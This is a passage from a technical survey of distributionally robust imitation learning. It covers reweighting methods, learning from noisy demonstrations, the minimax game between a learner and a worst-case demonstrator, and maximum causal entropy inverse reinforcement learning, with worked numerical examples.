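where x₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise, and ℓ_max is the largest loss on any recorded state. In the driving example with ε = 0.2, the best λ is 0.1, and the three terms are 0.09, 0.18 and 0.1, which again add up to 0.37. The adversary takes probability from the states that the learner fits best and puts it all on the state it fits worst. No environment may lead the demonstrator to that state so often, so the learner may end up preparing for something impossible.

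### When the log misrepresents the demonstrator's states

The same mathematics helps when the environment stays fixed but some states appear in the log too often or too rarely. For example, if a sensor keeps failing in summer, the log will contain too little summer driving. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, assuming that all of the demonstrator's recorded actions are correct.

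They adapt an example to show how misleading such a log can be. A task lasts 100 steps and gives one unit of reward for each correct step. The learner has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly at the first step, and if it does, it stays wrong for the rest of the task, so it loses 10 units on average. In an accurate log, the starting state makes up one entry in a hundred, so the learner's average error is 0.001. The classical bound multiplies this error by 100² and gives 10, which equals the average loss. If the starting state makes up only one entry in a thousand, the average error falls to 0.0001 and the formula gives 1, although the learner still loses 10 units on average.

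Seo and colleagues' method, DrilDICE, lets the adversary change how often each state appears, subject to the Bellman flow constraints. The adversary can no longer place all the probability on one difficult junction, because a car also has to spend time on the roads leading there. A penalty with strength α discourages distributions far from the log.

Solving the adversary's problem gives every recorded transition from s to s′ a weight,

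w = max( 0, (f′)⁻¹(e/α) ), with e = C(s) + γν(s′) − ν(s)

Here C(s) is the learner's current disagreement with the demonstrator in s, and f′ is the derivative of the function that defines the divergence. The numbers ν(s) come from the flow constraints and act like a value function for imitation errors, so a transition can also gain weight by leading to later errors. With the smoothed total variation that Seo and colleagues prefer, a transition with e/α = 0 keeps a weight of 1, one with e/α = 0.4 gets about 2.1, and one with e/α = −0.4 gets 0. The algorithm estimates ν, computes the weights and trains the policy on the reweighted log.

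Their first experiment used a grid of four rooms. One room made up 8.9% of the original data, and they raised its share to 40%. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100, the worst quarter of episodes averaged 55 for ordinary cloning, 56 for distributionally robust behavioural cloning and 80 for DrilDICE. They deliberately used a simple policy that could not fit every state, because reweighting has no effect when a policy matches the demonstrator everywhere and there are no errors for the adversary to emphasise.

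Seo and colleagues also rebalanced the data for simulated walking and running robots. In one test with a two-legged walker, ordinary cloning scored 22.9, distributionally robust cloning 45.1 and DrilDICE 73.7. DrilDICE had the highest average in 17 of 18 such tests, but its advantage depends heavily on the choice of divergence. With a smoothed chi-squared divergence, it scored only 30.5 in the same walker test. They found that the imitation error correlated only weakly with the score, so limiting the worst imitation error may do little to ensure that the robot walks well.

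Doko and colleagues deal with covariate shift differently, by avoiding any estimate of how often the demonstrator visits each state.

### Flow constraints for a changing environment

Applying the flow constraints to changed dynamics takes an extra step, because the constraints contain the transition probabilities, which are now unknown. Agrawal, Alvi and colleagues (2025), in *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning*, solve this by counting triples of state, action and next state. If ρ(s,a,s′) is the discounted number of visits to a triple, the constraint becomes

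Σ ρ(s,a,s′) = π_D(a|s) · [ p₀(s) + γ Σ ρ(u,b,s) ]

where the first sum runs over all next states s′ and the second over all states u and actions b that precede s. The transition probabilities have disappeared from the equation. One can recover them by dividing the visits to a triple by the total for its state and action. The adversary may therefore choose any table that satisfies the constraint and stays close to the recorded one, and the table describes the demonstrator acting in some environment.

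Agrawal, Alvi and colleagues tested the method, BE-DROIL, on four simulated robots after changing properties such as gravity, joint stiffness and motor strength. On three of them, its performance fell less than that of ordinary or distributionally robust cloning. On the fourth, HalfCheetah, its performance fell more steeply than that of distributionally robust cloning as damping and friction increased. They suggest this happened because they tuned BE-DROIL's settings on one robot and reused them on the rest, whereas the competing method's settings were tuned for each robot.

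BE-DROIL trains by reweighting recorded transitions, so if a heavier robot stumbles into postures that never occur in the log, no choice of weights can teach it to recover.

Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar apply the same ideas to behaviour foundation models. Such a model first learns from unlabelled exploration, then produces a different policy for each value of a short vector z. Imitating a new demonstrator only requires finding a suitable z, and the robust version chooses z for the worst allowed environment. The robust version took 5 minutes per task without flow constraints and 10 minutes with them, compared with 5 hours 23 minutes for distributionally robust cloning and 6 hours 10 minutes for BE-DROIL. These times exclude training the foundation model.

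Both robust versions lost performance more slowly than the non-robust one as the simulated physics changed, and the version with flow constraints generally did best. These differences were consistent with a million recorded exploration transitions but unclear with 100,000. A larger ambiguity set slightly lowered performance in the unchanged environment.

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem when the demonstrator and the learner act in different environments. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2021) bounds the learner's loss of performance in terms of the distance between the environments' transition probabilities. It also gives a robust version of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which performed more stably than the standard version when the environments differed in this way.

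### Control with a trusted demonstrator

Work in control theory covers physical disturbances in more detail. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues use the triangle inequality to bound the distance between the learner's real trajectory and the demonstrator's by the sum of two errors. The first comes from imperfect imitation in a known model of the system, and the second from differences between that model and reality. To reduce the first, they train the policy to match both the demonstrator's actions and how those actions change with the state. To reduce the second, they use an adaptive controller that compares the predicted state with the measured one and compensates for the difference while the machine runs.

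Their guarantee assumes that the system is stable under the demonstrator, meaning that in the model, trajectories from different starting points approach each other at a known exponential rate. A demonstrator who lets small deviations grow violates this assumption, but one who steadily follows a poor route can satisfy it.

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, add a worst case to the training. Around each state on the demonstrator's trajectory, the adversary picks a distribution within a Wasserstein ball, and the learner has to match the demonstrator there as well. Nobody recorded what the demonstrator does in these shifted states, so they extrapolate:

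π_D(y) ≈ π_D(x) + J(x)(y − x)

where x is a recorded state, y a nearby one and J(x) the rate at which the demonstrator's action changes with the state. This requires access to J, which an ordinary log of states and actions does not provide.

They also penalise the learner for coming too close to a region the designer has marked unsafe. For a Wasserstein radius r, an accepted risk δ and n straight boundaries, the required margin is r/√(δ/n), which is about 0.13 when r = 0.02, δ = 0.05 and n = 2.

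In their simulation, a drone imitated a demonstrator who flew a circle of radius 0.8 that touched two boundaries of the safe region. Without the penalty, the drone entered the unsafe region even when there were no disturbances. With the penalty and the worst-case training, it followed the circle closely in some places and cut inside it near the boundaries. Here the learner does correct the demonstrator, but only because the designer specified where the unsafe region is.

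### The demonstrator's action remains the target

All the robust cloning methods above treat whatever the demonstrator did or would do as the correct action. Seo and colleagues explicitly exclude noisy demonstrations. In an additional test with medium-quality demonstrations, they still used the demonstrated behaviour as the standard to imitate. Agrawal, Alvi and colleagues took their demonstrations from trained reinforcement learning policies and warn that their method may pass on biases or unsafe behaviour. In *Towards Offline Imitation Learning*, Agrawal lists changes in dynamics and demonstrations of varying quality as separate challenges.

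Suppose a demonstrator always brakes too late in fog, and fog is rare in the demonstrations. A learner that prepares for a foggier environment gives the demonstrations in fog more weight, so it more reliably learns to brake too late.

Random errors cause a different problem. In theory, the adversary changes only how often each state occurs, not what the demonstrator does there. But with continuous measurements such as speed and position, almost every recorded state is unique, so giving more weight to a state means giving more weight to one recorded action. If that action was a slip, the learner probably fits it badly, and the adversary gives more weight to actions the learner fits badly.

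### Ninety good demonstrations and ten bad ones

A single choice shows what happens when the adversary can reweight actions as well. In one state, 90 demonstrations take a good action and 10 take a bad one. The learner takes the good action with probability p. With the logarithmic loss, ordinary cloning minimises

−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.9. The loss is then about 0.11 on each good demonstration and 2.30 on each bad one.

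Suppose the learner instead minimises its average loss on the worst-fitted tenth of the demonstrations. This is DRO with an ambiguity set in which no demonstration may have more than ten times its original weight. At p = 0.9, the worst tenth consists of the ten bad demonstrations, so the learner lowers p to fit them better. It stops at p = 0.5, where every demonstration has a loss of 0.69, because lowering p further would make the good demonstrations the worst-fitted ones. The resulting policy no longer reflects that good actions outnumber bad ones nine to one in the demonstrations.

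A learner that drops the worst-fitted tenth does the opposite. It discards the ten bad demonstrations, fits the remaining 90 and ends up at p = 1. Milder versions of both objectives give less extreme results:

| What the learner minimises | Probability of the good action |
|---|---|
| Average loss on all 100 demonstrations | 0.90 |
| Average loss on the worst-fitted half | 0.80 |
| Average loss on the worst-fitted fifth | 0.50 |
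| Average loss on the worst-fitted tenth | 0.50 |
| Average loss after dropping the worst-fitted 5 | 0.95 |
| Average loss after dropping the worst-fitted 10 | 1.00 |

Pessimistic reweighting and trimming both single out the demonstrations with the highest loss. Reweighting treats a high loss as a failure of the learner and trimming treats it as a fault in the data, but the loss alone isn't enough to tell which is correct.

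Whether pessimism is right depends on why some demonstrations differ from the rest. Suppose a demonstrator drives along a road at 60 km/h in 90 recordings and at 40 km/h in the other 10, when the road is icy. The learner cannot detect ice and must choose one speed. Minimising the average squared error gives 58 km/h, minimising the error on the worst tenth gives 50, and dropping the worst tenth gives 60. The pessimistic learner, which chooses 50, is the safest of the three on ice, whereas the one that trimmed its data has discarded every recording made on ice. But if the ten slow readings came from a broken speedometer, the log would contain the same numbers and 60 km/h would be the right answer.

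Pessimistic reweighting therefore suits rare but correct behaviour that the learner would otherwise neglect, and trimming suits rare errors. Choosing between them requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. If the learner could detect ice, it could fit both speeds instead of compromising, so better sensors or a more flexible policy sometimes remove the conflict.

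When most demonstrations are wrong, the results reverse. With 10 good demonstrations and 90 bad ones, ordinary cloning takes the good action with probability 0.1, and trimming a tenth reduces this to 0. Minimising the loss on the worst tenth raises it to 0.5. The pessimistic learner does better only because it ignores the majority, and it still cannot identify the good action.

### Pessimism after removing outliers

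A learner can also discard some of the data before taking the worst case over the rest. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) do this in *DORO*, a general method for supervised learning. In each training batch, it discards the fixed fraction of examples with the highest loss and applies DRO to the rest. They found that this improved DRO's performance and stability.

In the example with 100 demonstrations, discarding the 5 worst-fitted and then minimising the loss on the worst half of the remaining 95 gives p ≈ 0.89. This is close to the result of ordinary cloning because the two corrections nearly cancel. Discarding 10 gives p = 1, however pessimistic the second step is. The result therefore depends on how many demonstrations the designer believes to be wrong. If the ten unusual ones are correct, discarding them means the second step can no longer give them more weight.

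Wasserstein balls also have trouble with outliers. Suppose that 10% of the recorded positions are wrong by 100 metres. Correcting them moves the data by an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 metres, so the ball needs a radius of at least 10 metres to contain the correct distribution. A ball of that size also lets the adversary move every position by 10 metres, which may make every useful policy perform badly in the worst case. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) sets one limit on the fraction of data that may be arbitrarily wrong and another on how far the rest may move, so the second limit can stay small.

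### Learning from noisy demonstrations

Some methods reduce the influence of errors without explicitly deciding which demonstrations to drop. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2021), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, use a symmetric loss, meaning that the losses for the two possible labels of an example always add up to the same constant c. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong at random, the expected loss is

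(1 − η)ℓ + η(c − ℓ) = (1 − 2η)ℓ + ηc

If η is below one half, minimising this is the same as minimising ℓ on correct labels. The logarithmic loss lacks this property because it grows without limit as the probability of a recorded action approaches zero.

In the 90-and-10 example, suppose the loss is one minus the probability the learner gives the recorded action. If p is the probability it gives the majority's action, the average loss is 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.9 − 0.8p, which is smallest at p = 1. The learner therefore takes the majority's action every time, and no one has to specify how many demonstrations are bad.

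Tangkaratt and colleagues apply the idea to a classifier that learns to distinguish demonstrations from the learner's own behaviour. They train two such classifiers, and each supplies labels for the other. The method requires that more than half of the demonstrated behaviour come from a good demonstrator and that the learner be able to act in the environment.

In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) divide a fixed log of demonstrations into batches, compute the average loss on each and minimise the median of these averages. If 10 of 100 demonstrations are bad and the log is divided into 25 batches of 4, at most 10 batches contain a bad demonstration. At least 15 batches are clean, which is a majority, so the median always lies between the losses of two clean batches. They prove that with a constant fraction of corrupted data, the method's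 error shrinks with more data at nearly the same rate as the error of cloning from clean demonstrations.

*Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (2021) also formulates the problem as a min-max, but uses it to filter the data. The method weights each demonstration using the policy's entropy and excludes those it identifies as adversarial. A method described as "robust" or "min-max" may therefore either raise or lower the weight of an unusual demonstration.

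### Using information from outside the log

Because rare errors and rare skill look the same in the log, several recent methods use other information. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) requires a small set of demonstrations verified as clean. It trains a classifier to tell these from the main log, then uses the classifier's output to estimate how many times more common each trajectory is in the verified set. The method caps these ratios and uses them as weights for cloning. It requires no knowledge of how the errors arose.

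In the 90-and-10 example, if all the verified demonstrations take the common action, its ratio is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 and the rare action's ratio is 0. If they all take the rare action, its ratio is 1/0.1 = 10 and the common action's ratio is 0. Cloning with these weights picks the verified action in both cases, even when nine in ten demonstrations take the other one. This result depends on accurate verification, and if the people who check the demonstrations share the demonstrator's bias, the learner keeps it.

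Outcomes can also provide the missing information. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) runs a trained robot policy on the task and records whether it succeeds. It then estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the expected success, and uses the estimates to select data. The method can therefore keep an unusual demonstration that helps and discard a common one that does harm. It needs trials on the robot and a way to recognise success, neither of which is available to a learner with only a log.

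Large robot datasets combine smaller datasets from many laboratories and machines. *Re-Mix* (2024), by Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, uses group DRO, in which the adversary weights these whole datasets instead of single demonstrations. It can't put all the weight on a few slips in one dataset, because the weights depend only on each dataset's average loss.

Plain group DRO can still give a noisy dataset too much weight. If the demonstrators choose between two equivalent actions at random, no policy can bring the average logarithmic loss on that dataset below 0.69, so group DRO would keep increasing its weight with no benefit. Hejna and colleagues therefore first train a reference policy and subtract its loss on each dataset. A dataset gains weight only if the learner is doing worse on it than the reference policy did. Policies trained with the resulting weights outperformed those trained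 with equal weights by 38% on average, and those trained with human-chosen weights by 32%.

The subtraction removes noise that no policy can predict, but does not measure the demonstrator's skill. A dataset from a demonstrator who always makes the same mistake is easy to fit, so both policies have a low loss on it and the difference is close to zero. This small difference does not lead Group DRO to increase the dataset's weight, but it does not identify the data as bad either.

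## The game between a learner and a worst-case demonstrator

An adversary that reweights recordings can only choose among things the demonstrator did. Chen and colleagues instead consider all policies that share certain averages of the demonstrator's behaviour, measured from the demonstrations, and prepare the learner for whichever of these policies is hardest to imitate. Bashiri and colleagues later generalised this method and named it Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning (DROIL).

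The game has two players. The learner chooses a policy p. The adversary chooses a policy q to stand in for the demonstrator, and must take it from an ambiguity set Ξ. The usual set contains every policy whose feature expectations equal the recorded averages μ̃:

Ξ = { q : μ(q) = μ̃ }

The learner pays the imitative loss L(p, q), which measures how far its behaviour is from the adversary's, and the adversary gains the same amount. DROIL looks for the learner's policy that achieves

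min over p of max over q in Ξ of L(p, q)

The worst-case demonstrator is the q that attains the maximum. Both players may choose at random among deterministic policies.

The designer picks the imitative loss to suit the task. Chen and colleagues use losses that compare the learner's state with the adversary's at each time step and add up the results. For a robot on a grid, the loss could be the distance between the two positions. The 0-1 loss is 1 when the two states differ and 0 when they match. Neither player's actions or luck affect the other, so a learner that perfectly copies a demonstrator that acts randomly can still have a positive loss. If each tosses a fair coin to choose between two lanes, they disagree half the time.

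### Why the learner has its own set of policies

The data limit what the demonstrator could have been like, so they constrain only the adversary, and the learner's own feature expectations need not match μ̃. Bashiri and colleagues contrast this with ordinary distributionally robust optimisation, where only the adversary has an ambiguity set and the learner adjusts the parameters of a fixed type of model. In DROIL, the learner and the adversary both search over whole policies.

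Separate sets also allow the learner and the demonstrator to have different bodies. Chen and colleagues give the example of a robot imitating a slower one that can walk over barriers. Their game gives the demonstrator and the learner different transition probabilities. The adversary's policy has to reproduce the recorded averages under the demonstrator's probabilities, while the learner's policy has to work under its own.

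They tested this with simulated navigation on a grid. In one experiment, the demonstrator always moved as intended, while the learner's moves succeeded with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. In another, 20 to 60 obstacles blocked the learner but not the demonstrator. In both, the policy from the game stayed closer to the demonstrator than the policy from maximum margin planning did.

### One decision with three actions

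Consider a demonstrator who makes a single choice among three actions and takes them with frequencies (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Under the 0-1 loss, if the learner plays the actions with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and the adversary with q₁, q₂, q₃, the expected loss is

1 − p₁q₁ − p₂q₂ − p₃q₃

Suppose first that the log records nothing. The adversary can then put all its probability on the action the learner plays least, so the learner should play all three equally. The adversary also plays uniformly, and the value of the game is 2/3.

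Now suppose the log records only the frequency of action 1. The adversary has to set q₁ = 0.6 but can divide the remaining 0.4 as it likes, and it does best to put all of it on whichever of actions 2 and 3 the learner plays less. The learner's worst-case loss is

1 − 0.6p₁ − 0.4 min(p₂, p₃)

A learner that always plays action 1 lowers the loss by 0.6, while one that splits its probability equally between actions 2 and 3 lowers it by only 0.2. The learner therefore always plays action 1, and the value of the game is 0.4. Because it plays action 1 with frequency 1, its policy lies outside the adversary's set. Copying the demonstrator's frequencies exactly would give a higher loss against the real demonstrator, 1 − 0.36 − 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.54.

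The logarithmic loss gives a different answer because it scores the learner as a forecaster. When only the first frequency is recorded, the learner plays (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and its expected loss is 0.95 however the adversary divides the remaining 0.4 between actions 2 and 3. A forecast of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would have a loss of 0.90 against the real demonstrator, but a loss of 1.23 against one who takes action 3 in place of action 2.

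The learner's policy depends heavily on which frequency the log contains:

| Recorded frequencies | Learner under 0-1 loss | Game value under 0-1 loss | Learner under logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Action 1 only | (1, 0, 0) | 0.40 | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| Action 2 only | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 0.65 | (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) |
| Action 3 only | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.55 | (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) |
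| All three | (1, 0, 0) | 0.40 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |

If the log contains only the frequency of action 2, which is 30%, the 0-1 learner plays actions 1 and 3 half the time each, although the demonstrator rarely plays action 3. Actions 1 and 3 together make up the other 70% of the demonstrator's choices, so mixing them equally matches the demonstrator 35% of the time, while always playing action 2 would match it 30% of the time. In general, when the log contains only one action's frequency, the 0-1 learner always plays that action if its frequency is above one third and never plays it if it is below.

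### What the game value guarantees

Let p\* be the learner's minimax policy and V the value of the game. If the real demonstrator's policy π_D belongs to Ξ, then

L(p\*, π_D) ≤ max over q in Ξ of L(p\*, q) = V

The inequality holds because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the loss for any one member. The equality holds by definition of the minimax policy. The learner's true imitative loss is therefore at most the game value, which the learner can compute without knowing the demonstrator's policy.

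This proof makes no assumption about the demonstrator's skill, so the guarantee holds even if the demonstrator is not always optimal. However, the guarantee only bounds the learner's distance from the demonstrator, which may not be useful when the demonstrator makes mistakes.

The true loss can be as large as the bound. Suppose a demonstrator has action frequencies (0.4, 0.6, 0) and the log records only the first frequency. Since 0.4 is above one third, the learner always plays action 1. The game value is 0.6, and so is the loss against the real demonstrator. Always playing action 2 would have reduced that loss by 0.2, to 0.4, but it would have given a loss of 1 against a demonstrator with frequencies (0.4, 0, 0.6), who would have produced the same log.

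The guarantee covers only the learner's policy. Bashiri and colleagues note that one can also use the adversary's equilibrium policy as the trained policy. In this example, the adversary's policy could be (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and its loss is 0.66 against every demonstrator in the set, above the bound of 0.6.

The proof by Chen and colleagues supports the claim that if π_D lies in Ξ with probability at least 1 − α, then the true loss exceeds V with probability at most α. Their printed theorem mistakenly has "at least V" instead of "exceeds V". That version is false for the demonstrator at (0.4, 0.6, 0), which certainly belongs to Ξ and for which the loss equals V.

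The main check is whether Ξ contains the real demonstrator. A log gives sample averages, which rarely equal the true feature expectations. If a demonstrator takes action 1 with probability 0.6, only about 8% of logs with 100 recordings will show a frequency of exactly 0.6. If Ξ requires an exact match, it excludes the real demonstrator for all the other logs. Allowing a difference of up to 0.1 in either direction includes the demonstrator for about 97% of logs, but it raises the game value from 0.4 to 0.5 when the recorded frequency is 0.6.

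Exact matching can even leave the set empty when the environment is random. If a traffic light is red half the time regardless of what the driver does, and six of ten demonstrations included a red light, no policy matches the recorded average in expectation. Bashiri and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the recorded averages are the true expectations of some policy, which need not be optimal.

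The guarantee also assumes that the transition probabilities are correct, because the game uses them to compute both the feature expectations and the loss. It further assumes that the demonstrator the learner is later compared with behaves like the one who produced the logged demonstrations.

### Fisher consistency

Each additional feature removes policies from Ξ, so recording more correct averages can lower the game value but never raise it. In the limit, the features are so rich that only the demonstrator's own policy fits. The adversary then has no choice left, and the game becomes

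min over p of L(p, π_D)

The learner now minimises its true imitative loss, which is how Chen and colleagues prove that the method is Fisher consistent. Maximum margin planning lacks this property even for the 0-1 loss. When three actions have frequencies of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, maximum margin planning scores them equally, but a learner that plays the game with all three recorded always takes action 1, the most frequent.

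The proof assumes exact feature expectations, which in general require unlimited data, and features rich enough to identify the policy. For a stationary policy, one feature per state-action pair is enough, because the feature expectations are then the occupancy measure, which determines the policy in every state the demonstrator visits. A task with 10,000 states and five actions would need 50,000 such features, and the log would have to be large enough to estimate all their expectations.

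Unlimited data cannot make up for missing features. If the demonstrator's action frequencies are (0.4, 0.6, 0), a learner that records only the first frequency has a loss of 0.6 however many demonstrations it sees. If it records only the second instead, it chooses action 2 and its loss falls to 0.4.

Consistency also depends on the chosen loss. Under the 0-1 loss, the best imitation of a single choice is the demonstrator's most frequent action, whether or not that action is good.

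### Generalised entropy

When the game has an equilibrium, the adversary can equally well go first, so the value is also

V = max over q in Ξ of [ min over p of L(p, q) ]

The inner minimum is the smallest expected loss a learner could achieve if it knew q. It is called the generalised entropy of q, written H(q). The worst-case demonstrator is therefore the policy in Ξ with the greatest generalised entropy. It is the least predictable behaviour that fits the data, with predictability measured by the loss.

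The idea comes from information theory. Topsøe (1979), in *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, described a game between an observer, who chooses a code for reporting what happens, and nature, which chooses the probabilities. The observer's loss is the average length of the code words. An efficient binary code gives short words to likely events, so an event of probability ¼ gets a word of length −log₂ ¼ = 2. Nature may use only distributions consistent with what is known about the system, but the observer may use any code. DROIL has the same asymmetry. Topsøe proved that if the consistent distributions form a convex set with a finite maximum entropy, the value of the game is that maximum, and the observer has exactly one optimal code.

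Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, extended the result from code lengths to other losses. Each loss has its own entropy:

| Loss | Generalised entropy of q | For (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ (Shannon entropy) | 0.90 |
| 0-1 | 1 − the largest qᵢ | 0.40 |
| Brier (squared distance between forecast and outcome) | 1 − Σ qᵢ² | 0.54 |

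The entry for the 0-1 loss follows from the formula 1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ, which is smallest when the learner puts all its probability on the largest qᵢ. When the learner predicts a number under squared-error loss, the generalised entropy is the variance.

At an equilibrium, the adversary's policy has the greatest entropy in Ξ and the learner's policy is a best response to it. Under the 0-1 loss, some best responses to the adversary's policy can do worse than the equilibrium policy against other demonstrators. With nothing recorded, the adversary plays all three actions equally, and every policy has a loss of 2/3 against it. Always playing action 1 is therefore a best response, but its loss is 1 against a demonstrator who never takes action 1. Only the uniform policy guarantees a loss of no more than 2/3 against every demonstrator. Grünwald and Dawid warn that one has to choose carefully among the best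 responses in such cases. Under the logarithmic loss, the best response is unique because the best forecast of a known distribution is that distribution, so both players have the same policy at equilibrium.

One of Grünwald and Dawid's examples has three outcomes, −1, 0 and 1, and a known average. These could be the left, middle and right lanes of a road, with a logged average position of 0.25. Under the 0-1 loss, the learner drives in the middle lane with probability 1/3, in the right lane with probability 2/3 and never in the left lane. Its loss is 1 if the demonstrator is on the left, 2/3 if in the middle and 1/3 if on the right, which is 2/3 − x/3 for a demonstrator in lane x. So the expected loss is 2/3 − 0.25/3 ≈ 0.58 for every demonstrator with the recorded average, and the adversary cannot increase it. Grünwald and Dawid call such a policy an equaliser.

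The learner's average position in this example is 0.67, well to the right of the demonstrator's 0.25. Under the logarithmic loss, the learner's probabilities are about 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47, and its average is exactly 0.25. The learner matches the demonstrator's average because that is the best strategy in the game, although the rules allow any forecast.

This gives a reason to maximise entropy that does not depend on intuitions about ignorance, but it does depend on how good the reasons are for preparing for the worst case. Grünwald and Dawid decline to advocate either principle and note that minimax methods also have problems.

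### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a game

Bashiri and colleagues show that MaxEnt IRL is DROIL with the logarithmic loss. Suppose first that the environment is deterministic, so that a policy amounts to a distribution over trajectories. The learner chooses a probability p(ξ) for each trajectory ξ, and the adversary chooses q(ξ) so that the average features under q equal μ̃. The loss is −log p(ξ), averaged over trajectories drawn from q.

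Consider a learner that uses the exponential formula

p_w(ξ) = exp(w·f(ξ)) / Z(w)

where f(ξ) contains the total features of ξ, w their weights in the reward, and Z(w) the sum of exp(w·f(ξ)) over all trajectories. Its loss on a trajectory is log Z(w) − w·f(ξ), which is linear in the features. Since every q in the set has average features μ̃, the expected loss is

log Z(w) − w·μ̃

for all of them. The exponential policy is therefore an equaliser.

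Now choose w so that p_w has average features μ̃. Then p_w belongs to the adversary's set, and its constant loss equals its entropy, H(p_w). No other forecast has a smaller worst-case loss, because the adversary can always play q = p_w, and every forecast has a logarithmic loss of at least H(p_w) against that distribution. No other q in the set has a larger entropy either, because the entropy of q is the smallest loss any forecast can achieve against it, and p_w achieves a loss of H(p_w). The exponential policy is therefore both the learner's minimax strategy and the maximum entropy distribution in the set, which is the model that MaxEnt IRL uses.

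The right weights minimise log Z(w) − w·μ̃. This is the average logarithmic loss on the demonstrations, so minimising it makes the demonstrations as likely as possible. In the example with three actions, if the only feature is 1 for action 1 and 0 otherwise, the model gives the actions probabilities proportional to eʷ, 1 and 1. Matching the frequency of 0.6 requires eʷ = 3, which gives the (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) found earlier. If the demonstrator always took action 1, no finite weight would match the data, so the argument also requires that the recorded averages are not on the boundary of the set of possible averages.

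Part of this connection was known before DROIL. The abstract of Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior* (2010), describes a related maximum entropy method as minimising the worst-case logarithmic loss of its predictions. DROIL puts that result in a framework where the designer can choose another loss.

The logarithmic loss is unusual in this framework because the minimax theorem that Bashiri and colleagues rely on does not cover it. The theorem requires a bilinear payoff, one that is linear in each player's choice separately, as the 0-1 loss is. The logarithmic loss, −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, is linear in the adversary's probabilities but not in the learner's. For example, a forecaster who gives each of two actions a probability of one half always has a loss of 0.69, while one who tosses a coin and then declares one of the actions certain has an infinite expected loss. In a bilinear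 game the two would be equivalent. The argument above is therefore needed to show that a solution exists for MaxEnt IRL.

Chen and colleagues object to the logarithmic case on practical grounds, because the sum Z(w) includes trajectories that no demonstrator would take, and these can restrict the weights. In their example, a trajectory can go around a loop any number of times before it ends, and each time there are two equivalent ways round. If each loop has cost C, the 2ⁱ trajectories with i loops together contribute an amount proportional to 2ⁱ exp(−iC) to Z(w), and the sum is finite only if C is greater than log 2, about 0.69. MaxEnt IRL therefore cannot infer a smaller cost for the loop, even if no demonstration goes near it. Removing an irrelevant loop from the model can greatly change the inferred costs. Chen and colleagues' own method does not need this sum.

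### Random environments and causal entropy

When the environment is random, the players control their actions but not the states that result. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out that the trajectory distribution with the greatest entropy may not have this form, in which case no policy can produce it.

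Even when the search is limited to distributions that a policy can produce, maximising the total entropy of a trajectory favours some actions merely because their results are unpredictable. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split this entropy into the uncertainty of the actions and the uncertainty of the transitions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the transition part "bonus entropy".

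A naive extension of the exponential formula, which multiplies exp(w·f(ξ)) by the transition probabilities, makes the model take too many risks. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with a choice between a safe route and a shortcut that may end badly. Suppose the safe route has a reward of 0, and the shortcut has a reward of 2 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of −4. The naive formula gives the safe route a weight of 1, the successful shortcut ½e² ≈ 3.7 and the failed shortcut almost none. The model takes the shortcut 79% of the time because the formula treats the shortcut's outcome as a choice rather than as chance.

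Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved this by counting only the uncertainty in each action, given what the demonstrator knows at the time. The causal entropy of a policy π is

E[ Σₜ −γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

The policy that maximises it while matching the feature expectations satisfies three equations:

Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

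V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

These equations resemble the usual planning equations, except that V(s) is a smoothed maximum of Q(s,a) over the actions instead of the largest Q(s,a). The average over the next state s′ is now inside the exponent, so a lucky result can no longer outweigh a bad average. In the example, Q is −4 for the shortcut and 0 for the safe route, and the model takes the shortcut only 2% of the time.

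The game argument still works with this policy. At each step the learner forecasts the demonstrator's next action from the current state, and its loss is

−log π(a|s) = V(s) − w·φ(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]

In the sum of discounted losses along a trajectory, each later V cancels on average with the one subtracted at the step before, leaving E[V(s₀)] − w·μ̃. This value is the same for every demonstrator with the recorded feature expectations, so the policy is again an equaliser. The rest of the proof holds with causal entropy in place of trajectory entropy. If the environment is deterministic, including the starting state, V(s₀) equals log Z(w) and the result is the original MaxEnt IRL. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also notes that the two methods are identical when the transitions are deterministic.

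Games with additive losses, such as the distance between two positions on a grid, do not need this correction because each player chooses only a policy, and the transition probabilities are constants in the expected loss.

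## Solving the game in a Markov decision process

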